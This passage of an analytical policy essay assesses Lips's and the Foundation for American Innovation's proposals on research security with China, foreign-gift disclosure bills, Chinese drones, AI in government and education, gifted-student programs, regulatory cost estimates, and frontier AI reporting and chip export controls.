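Lips describes a second leak that occurs after research funding is awarded, when scientists choose their collaborators and publish. His evidence is *CCP on the Quad*, a September 2024 report by the Republican staff of two House committees. The staff searched for papers published since 2014 that acknowledged Pentagon or intelligence funding and had at least one author at a Chinese institution. They found 8,829 papers with Pentagon funding and 185 with intelligence funding.

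An acknowledgement shows only that American money supported some part of the work, not how much or whether any of it went to the Chinese author. The staff explained in a footnote that the Pentagon typically funds a researcher to work on a topic, and the researcher then collaborates with others. The count also doesn't show who learned more from whom.

The staff wrote that the "vast majority" of the Pentagon-funded papers concerned dual-use (both civilian and military), critical or emerging technologies. But the sixteen categories in their chart of "strategic technologies" add up to 8,829 papers, which is all of them. The two largest categories are advanced materials, with 2,194 papers, and biology and biotechnology, with 1,759. The three that the staff singled out as directly relevant to weapons (hypersonics, directed energy, and nuclear and high-energy physics) total 121 papers, or about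 1.4 percent.

The staff also reported that more than 2,000 papers had co-authors in China's "defense research and industrial base." Their definition includes about 60 leading universities that a Chinese defense agency helps supervise, such as Tsinghua and Peking, so it seems to cover academics there even in fields like biology.

A small number of papers could still do serious harm. The staff read only a small sample, but it included work on high-performance explosives and on tracking underwater targets. Their best argument is that people who develop a technology together learn a great deal that never appears in the published paper. They also point out that the law is inconsistent. An American company needs a license to send certain technologies to Tianjin University, which is on a Commerce Department blacklist, but an American professor may work with the same university to develop more advanced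 technologies if the work is fundamental research.

This is a good reason to look closely at collaborations with blacklisted institutions, though not at every one of the 8,829 papers. The number of such papers had also been falling since 2018, and the staff expected just over 500 in 2024. The House China committee has since made the same case about the Energy Department in *Containment Breach*.

Lips responded to the 8,829 papers by saying that agencies should vet applications better. But the Chinese co-authors may not have applied for anything, and an American applicant may not meet them until after the award. The House staff's proposal to restrict collaboration with blacklisted entities after an award fits the staff's evidence better.

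### Sharing information and its risks

After the 2001 terrorist attacks, Congress required the intelligence and security agencies to share information and improve vetting. Lips wants a similar requirement for threats to research, with the White House science office coordinating the agencies that award grants. GAO had already recommended that the office take on the task, but according to Lips, the office had not done so by October 2024.

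The comparison with terrorism has limits. Counterterrorism checks look for a few dangerous people, but thousands of scientists have some connection with a Chinese university, and an agency has to judge which connections matter. Information sharing can also disappoint even when Congress orders it, as happened with the 2015 cybersecurity law.

Still, some coordination seems overdue. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* lists minimum standards for risk assessment across agencies as an option for Congress. Common standards would at least keep agencies from disagreeing about whether the same applicant is a security risk.

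Lips returned to the subject in July 2025 with the paper *Securing American Innovation by Improving Research Security*, written with his FAI colleagues Lars Erik Schönander and Elsa Johnson (Foundation for American Innovation, *Quarterly Update Q3 2025*, 2025). Johnson had investigated Chinese espionage at Stanford University, so she added first-hand knowledge of a campus to an argument Lips had based mainly on congressional and GAO reports.

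By then the rules were stricter than those Zhu had faced. UCLA's *Malign Foreign Talent Recruitment Programs* explains that current members of such programs cannot take part in federally funded research. Since June 2025, lead researchers on recent NSF grants have also had to certify every year that they do not belong to one. An NSF official told The Washington Times in 2024 that the agency could identify undisclosed memberships through its own data analysis. Scientists now share more of the legal liability for omissions with their universities, according to *Federal Policies on Research Security and the Shifting Balance of Legal Liability* (2026).

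In August 2025 the Department of Education and the government's counterintelligence center sent universities a bulletin, *Safeguarding Academia* (2025). It lists warning signs, such as social media messages requesting access to research, and mentions universities fined for failing to disclose researchers' affiliations with China. Such general advice may help a university, but it is much less useful to a grant officer than the information about particular applicants that Lips seems to have in mind.

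More screening also creates a risk of discrimination. In January 2026, GAO recommended that five agencies assess whether their research security processes protect applicants from it. NASA and the National Institutes of Health agreed, and NSF said it would consider doing so. The Energy Department refused, saying it had designed its process to be nondiscriminatory, and the Pentagon did not comment. Lips often relies on GAO to show that vetting is too weak, and this recommendation deserves the same attention from him.

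The worry comes partly from the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), many of the high-profile indictments of Chinese researchers in those years collapsed, and researchers who stayed in the United States said they worked under suspicion. The Federation of American Scientists says that prosecutors struggled to prove in court that scientists who concealed foreign ties were spying, and that Beijing has used these failures to turn scientists and Asian Americans against the government.

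Heavy-handed security could therefore drive away the people it is supposed to keep. Gannon et al. (2025) argue in *Reconsidering Research Security* that the United States also has to stay ahead of China by investing in scientists and laboratories. Lips accepts part of this argument, and in his education work he calls for training more American scientists. When the interviewer asked whether anyone properly vetted the loyalties of Chinese people working in American universities, Lips said he didn't know, then defended welcoming foreign students, saying "Academic exchange is critical." He objected to secrecy about who funds and shapes research programs.

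### Foreign gifts and the DETERRENT Act

Since 1986, Section 117 of the Higher Education Act has required colleges to report large foreign gifts and contracts. The threshold is now $250,000. For decades the Department of Education hardly enforced the law. Lips wrote that the first Trump administration uncovered more than $6 billion in unreported money after a critical Senate investigation in 2019. The House staff found that the Biden administration then opened no enforcement actions in four years.

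Lips supports the DETERRENT Act, which would lower the reporting threshold to $50,000, and to zero for China and other "countries of concern." The bill would also prohibit contracts with those countries unless a college obtained a temporary waiver, according to *Myth vs. Fact* (2026) by FDD Action, an advocacy group that supports the bill. The group's other leaflet, *Support the DETERRENT Act* (2026), describes fines tied to the value of the unreported money and the loss of access to federal student aid for repeat violators.

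The penalties look more useful than the lower threshold, because the worst known failures involved sums that colleges already had to report. Ripon Advance reports that two House Republicans accused Berkeley of failing to disclose $240 million from the Chinese government, almost a thousand times the current threshold. Lips may agree, since he also wanted the department to enforce the existing law.

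Universities object that the bill largely duplicates disclosure rules they already follow. The Association of American Universities (AAU) also warns about a database the bill would create. The database would omit the names of faculty and staff, but anyone could still obtain them through a freedom of information request. That could expose researchers with harmless foreign contracts to the same suspicion that followed the China Initiative. But the bill's provisions on disclosure by individuals are the most relevant to the UCLA case, where the concern was a professor's own ties, not gifts to his university.

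Lips and the universities agree that the government's website should make its data easier to use. In 2024 Lips complained that the public could hardly see where the money went, and FAI built a sample dashboard to show how the site could work. The department launched a new portal in January 2026. In June the AAU complained in *America Must Continue Leading the World in Science* (RealClearEducation, 2026) that users still could not sort the data by the year of a gift or contract. Fixing this would not require a new law.

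The House passed the DETERRENT Act in December 2023, but the Senate did not take it up. The House passed it again in March 2025, by 241 votes to 169, according to FDD Action's *DETERRENT Act National Security Fact Sheet* (2026). The bill was still pending in June 2026, when the AAU was arguing against it, and appears not to have become law since. If the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

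### The SAFE Research Act

Another bill, the SAFE Research Act, would go further than anything Lips proposed in 2024. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House China committee, offered it in August 2025 as an amendment to the annual defense bill (Moolenaar 2025, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8*). It would bar federal research agencies from funding a scientist who is affiliated with a "hostile foreign entity" or has research collaborators who are.

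This would cover the co-authors that applicant vetting misses. How much research it would stop depends on the definition of "hostile". A definition as broad as the House staff's idea of China's defense base would cut American grantees off from China's best universities, in harmless fields as well as sensitive ones. The SAFE Research Act appears not to have become law by late 2026.

In March 2026, Moolenaar demanded that NSF suspend funding for the University of Washington and Texas A&M, which share $67 million under a government research security program to help other institutions protect their research. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Demands the National Science Foundation Suspend Award Funding* (2026), researchers at both universities had collaborated with scientists affiliated with the Chinese military.

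### Chinese drones

Lips has also worried about what the government buys from China. In *Congress Should Restrict Federal Use of Chinese Drones* (August 2023), Schönander and Lips supported a proposal to stop the Federal Aviation Administration, which owned more than a dozen Chinese drones, from using them to inspect its facilities. They also urged state and local governments to ground theirs. Congress has since banned federal agencies from buying or using drones from Chinese firms such as DJI, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Chinese Drone Flying in Your Neighborhood*. The paper warns that companies may evade the ban by rebranding. A Lawfare article criticized an earlier bill for its many exemptions. A ban on drones is easier to defend than a ban on co-authors because agencies can buy other drones, though these may cost more.

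## AI in government, schools and work, and the regulation of AI

Lips mostly treats AI as a tool that government and schools could use, and as a reason to train more scientists. He offered an early version of the first idea in his September 2023 testimony on GAO, when he suggested using the agency's data scientists to catch bad payments sooner.

### Checking payments before they go out

Federal agencies made an estimated $247 billion in improper payments in fiscal 2022, including $200 billion in overpayments. Not all of the rest was lost money, because underpayments also count as improper. GAO thought the true total was probably higher because the estimate left out some risky programs.

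Auditors usually examine payments after agencies have made them. They check a sample, estimate how many were wrong and recommend changes, while the agency tries to recover money that the recipient may already have spent. A check before payment compares each claim with other records, such as lists of people who have died. Lips wanted GAO to move toward "real-time auditing" and to borrow methods from private companies, but he did not explain how this would work.

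The job would go to GAO's Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team, which since 2019 has done the work of the Office of Technology Assessment, a science advisory agency that Congress closed in 1995. Lips thought the team had too little independence as one of many teams inside GAO, so he wanted Congress to authorize it separately. He also suggested annual hearings on improper payments.

GAO is not well suited to this kind of check because it cannot stop a payment. It would need live access to other agencies' records, and if it started approving payments, it would later have to audit its own decisions. It would probably be better for the paying agencies to run the checks and for GAO to test how well they work.

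Any such check will also make mistakes. Suppose that 5 percent of payments are improper, and that a program catches 90 percent of those but wrongly flags 5 percent of the proper ones. Out of 1,000 payments, it would catch 45 of the 50 improper ones and hold up about 48 proper ones, so more than half of its warnings would be false. False warnings do more harm before payment than in an ordinary audit, where they waste an auditor's time, because a delayed payment can leave someone without rent money. Having a person review each warning would help but would slow the process.

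GAO listed ten uses of AI in March 2026, five of which were in operation. None checks payments in real time. The closest to Lips's idea is a tool that sorts through the findings of audits of organizations that receive federal money and predicts where problems are likely. Another identifies audits that Congress has ordered in legislation and flags possible duplicates, which could help produce the list of mandates to repeal that Lips requested in 2026.

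One of GAO's prototypes looks for "unclaimed benefits" from past recommendations. If it works, GAO's reported return on investment could rise without any improvement in its audits, which would complicate the comparisons Lips often makes.

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) makes a broader case for AI in government in *Developing an AI Action Plan* (2025), a comment sent to the Trump administration in March 2025. The comment is written in the first person but names no author, so its views can't be credited to Lips. It warns that cheap AI could swamp public offices with legitimate requests, such as lawsuits and comments on proposed rules, unless the offices adopt AI just as fast. GAO already has one small defense against this, a tool that groups public comments on regulations by theme.

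The same author warned that AI could also make enforcement too effective, creating a world of "perfect compliance" and surveillance. This is also a fair objection to real-time auditing, because a payment check will catch more errors if it can search more personal records.

### An AI hub for education research

*Advanced Talent Development at NSF* (Lips, May 2026) asks House appropriators to have NSF build an "evidence hub", a public website that uses AI to give parents, teachers and school leaders summaries of research on teaching science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Lips's draft text would give NSF 180 days to launch the site and require researchers with NSF education grants to report their results in plain language.

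Matthew Barry of Learn Capital, which invests in education companies, had already proposed a similar tool. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Using AI to Make Research More Accessible and Ultimately Improve Learning* quotes him describing it as "ChatGPT meets JSTOR", referring to the online library of academic journals. Barry's version would tailor its advice to the user's situation.

Lips argues that schools have gained little from decades of federally funded research. His example is the "science of reading", a body of evidence on how children learn to read, which he says public schools ignored despite clear federal recommendations. This is an odd example to support a hub, because if schools ignored clear recommendations, a better summary would not have solved the problem. The Education Department's What Works Clearinghouse has also reviewed studies for teachers since the early 2000s,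 so Lips needs to explain what AI would add.

It could add speed. Walker, Fesler and colleagues counted 52 studies that could test the effects of generative AI in education, up from 20 in their March 2026 review. A printed guide from that spring would already be out of date. But 52 studies is not many once they are divided among ages, subjects and products, and a fluent AI summary might hide how little evidence lies behind it. GAO requires that a person review AI-generated material before auditors use it and that the material rest on checkable sources. Lips's draft text has no such rule, though it would be easy to add one.

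Two weeks later, in testimony to Senate appropriators, Lips mentioned the hub only as one option and gave no draft text for it. He also asked the Senate to let NSF move money from education research to programs for talented students, which might leave less new research for the hub to summarize.

Lips also suggested making research more useful through an Open Education Technology Fund that would pay for free courses and software. This seems more promising for a student whose school offers no advanced mathematics, because the student could take a free course even if the school ignores the research.

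### Workers and the AI Action Plan

On July 21, 2025, the Foundation for American Innovation published Lips's paper *Preparing American Students and Workers for the AI Workforce Transformation*, which makes recommendations to the White House and executive branch. Two days later the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan, which covers the same subject. The paper came too late to have had much influence on the plan, which must have been nearly finished by then.

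FAI submitted its comment to the administration in March, four months before the plan came out. Several of the comment's proposals for workers resemble items the US Department of Labor listed when the plan came out.

| FAI comment, March 2025 | Labor Department's items in the plan, July 2025 | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Let people whose jobs are at high risk from AI use services for laid-off workers | Fund rapid retraining for displaced workers, and explain how funds can help workers at risk | Close |
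| Put short courses in AI skills first in local training | Make AI skills a core aim of education and workforce funding | Close |
| Offer grants to test AI-assisted retraining | Pilot new ways to retrain workers | Close |
| Track whether workers in affected industries find new jobs | Set up a research hub to study AI adoption, job losses and wages | Partial |
| Favor work that AI is less likely to replace, such as the trades | Expand apprenticeships in jobs that AI infrastructure needs | Partial |
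| Give states more waivers from federal training rules | No counterpart | None |
| Collect better data from the notices employers file before mass layoffs | No counterpart | None |

This much agreement is weak evidence of influence, since almost anyone asked how to help workers through a technological change would suggest retraining and pilot projects. The proposal on layoff notices was more distinctive, and including it would have improved the plan. These notices can show job losses before they happen, while a research hub that relies on surveys may find out months later.

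The plan also includes items that the comment lacks, such as introducing middle and high school students to jobs in AI infrastructure. Another, which Coppes describes in *White House Unveils AI Action Plan*, instructs the Treasury to clarify that employers can often offer AI training tax-free.

FAI's author and the Labor Department differ more over how they expect AI to affect jobs. FAI's author thought AI would probably surpass people at most intellectual tasks within a year or two, and compared the possible effect to the loss of up to 2 million manufacturing jobs after China joined the World Trade Organization. The comment also gives two reasons for hope. AI should affect many regions and income levels at once, so new jobs may be closer to the people who need them, and it should make retraining easier. Deputy Labor Secretary Keith Sonderling was less worried, writing in *The Trump Administration’s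 AI Action Plan is bringing agility to America’s workforce* (2025) that the greatest challenge would probably be the speed of change, not job loss.

The choice of training depends on who is right, because a short course in using AI prepares workers well for an office job that changes, but not for one that disappears. The administration has emphasized short courses. In August 2025 the US Department of Labor (2025) told states how they could use money from the main federal job training law to teach AI skills, and it later published a framework for what such courses should cover. Sonderling planned to open the research hub in January 2026, along with a set of pilots.

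The plan's section on workers builds on two executive orders from April 2025, according to CSET's *Promises and Progress*. One expands apprenticeships and training for skilled trades. The other, described in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), promotes early training in AI for young people. Lips does not seem to have commented on either order, and his own education proposals target a much smaller group of students.

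### Advanced talent development

Lips uses the term "advanced talent development" for finding high-ability pupils and giving them harder work earlier. *Winning the Talent Race* (2026), a Foundation for American Innovation paper he co-wrote, calls on President Trump to issue an executive order creating a national strategy for it. The National Science Foundation and the departments of Education, Energy and Defense would lead the work. The paper's model is the National Defense Education Act of 1958, which Congress passed after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite.

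The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) argues that a few people make most of the important discoveries and that American schools fail to identify many of these people. In *Supporting Advanced Education at the Department of Education* (2026), Robert Bellafiore, FAI's managing director for policy, told House appropriators that the top 1 percent of inventors produce five to ten times as many patents as the average inventor, and that the top 1 percent of scientists receive more than a fifth of all academic citations. FAI's *The United States Needs a “Science of Advanced Education”* cites a 2019 Purdue University estimate that schools overlook more than 3 million children who could be identified as gifted.

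These figures don't fit together very well. Patents and citations show who succeeded as an adult, often with the help of a good laboratory or a famous supervisor. They don't show whether a school could have identified the same people at age ten. Three million children is about 6 percent of the roughly 50 million in public schools, a much larger group than the few Bellafiore has in mind.

The paper also cites better evidence, including studies that followed exceptionally talented students over many years. Students who were identified early and took advanced courses often did very well, though it is harder to know how well they would have done otherwise. Lips and his co-author also cite evidence that advanced instruction itself benefits students, which matters more for deciding what schools should do.

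Lips's most concrete proposal is to bring back NSF's Young Scholars Program, which offered summer and after-school courses to talented students in grades 7 through 12 from 1988 to 1996. It served about 18,000 students, or just over 2,000 a year. A revival on that scale would reach fewer than one in a thousand of the overlooked children each year. Lips doesn't say what became of the original students, who would now be in their forties and fifties. Surveying a sample of them would be an inexpensive way to test his idea.

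His two versions of the program also differ. He asked the House for summer courses on May 8 and the Senate for scholarships on May 22, though he still called it critical that students have mentors. Students meet scientists in a summer course, but a scholarship doesn't provide that contact unless NSF arranges it. Both drafts only "encourage" NSF to act and would go in a committee report, so NSF could do very little, as GAO seems to have done with the deadlines pilot.

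Bellafiore's requests to the Education Department would reach more children. He wants states to find students who are ready for harder work by using the tests that federal law already requires in grades 3 through 8. He also wants the department to collect data on universal screening, in which a school tests every child, and automatic enrollment, in which a school places qualified students in advanced classes unless they opt out.

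Using tests that everyone takes also helps answer the main objection to gifted programs, that they favor children whose parents know how to apply. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Finding the Lost Einsteins* (2026) criticizes Zohran Mamdani's campaign plan to end gifted admissions for kindergartners in New York City, and similar efforts to stop separating math students by ability in San Francisco and Cambridge, Massachusetts. But someone who doubts that a test of four-year-olds measures talent may still want advanced math for twelve-year-olds, and most of FAI's proposals concern older children.

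President Trump does not appear to have responded to the request for an executive order.

### Counting the cost of rules

Lips's main complaint about regulation is that Congress cannot check it. In 2022 federal agencies issued more than 3,000 documents that he considered regulatory, including 265 "significant rules", with a total estimated cost of over $117 billion. Congress gets estimates for bills from CBO but has no equivalent for rules. Some scholars want a new office to provide them. In his 2023 testimony Lips proposed a smaller step, a team inside GAO that would produce nonpartisan estimates of the cost of federal rules.

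GAO already reports to Congress on major rules under the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that lets Congress overturn them. Those reports mostly cover whether the agency followed the required procedures. In 2000, Congress approved something closer to Lips's idea, a three-year pilot in which GAO would review economically significant rules, but never funded it. Lips presents the pilot as a precedent, but it is also a warning that Congress could approve his idea without funding it.

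The team would need to estimate benefits as well as costs, though Lips mentions only cost estimates. If a rule cost $1 billion and prevented $3 billion in damage, a report listing only the cost would mislead Congress. The team would also have little to say about most of the AI policy described above, because it came through executive orders and a national strategy rather than formal rules.

### Frontier models and chip exports

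Lips appears to have published nothing on rules for frontier AI (the most capable models), alignment, or catastrophic risk from AI. FAI's March 2025 comment discusses frontier AI rules and catastrophic risk at length. It recommends light regulation of AI in general but close government attention to the strongest systems.

Much of this attention would be voluntary. Lips supported the AI Safety Institute's testing of models for national security threats and wanted it to test Chinese models such as DeepSeek's too. The institute, a government body, has since been renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A new operations center would monitor AI progress around the clock. The "evaluations ecosystem" listed in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* has a similar aim.

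Other measures proposed in FAI's comment would be compulsory. The center would use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to obtain information from AI companies. The comment also called for restoring a version of President Biden's rule, which President Trump had revoked, requiring developers of powerful models to report to the government. Biden's rule applied to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The new version would instead cover only models significantly better than existing ones at dangerous tasks, such as helping to make biological weapons.

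An ability test measures danger better than computing power does, because developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less computing power. But a company knows roughly how much computing power it will use before it starts training, and may not know what the model can do until training ends. The author wanted reports from companies that merely intend to build such models, which would be difficult to require under a test that nobody can apply in advance. A rule could use computing power to determine who reports early and the ability test to determine who has to report more.

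The comment generally praises deregulation but takes a stricter position on chips. The author argued that export controls had slowed China's construction of AI data centers, and that without them China might already be ahead. Enforcement was the problem, because the Commerce Department bureau in charge had two Mandarin speakers and two inspection officers for all of China, and needed about $25 million a year for five years to modernize its computers.

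The author proposed banning sales of two more Nvidia chips, the H20 and B20, to China, rewarding people who report smuggling, and having the government study a way to check where exported chips are. A trusted server would send a chip a message and time the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is within a certain distance. A slow reply is weaker evidence because an ordinary network delay could cause it, so inspectors would still have to follow up. Testing this method before requiring it seems sensible, and the author asked only for a feasibility study and possible pilots abroad, with no such requirement for American buyers.

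The comment does not discuss whether federal law should preempt (override) state AI laws. The GAO review team Lips described would not help Congress much with that decision, because it would estimate the cost of federal rules, not the cost of the state laws that preemption would remove.
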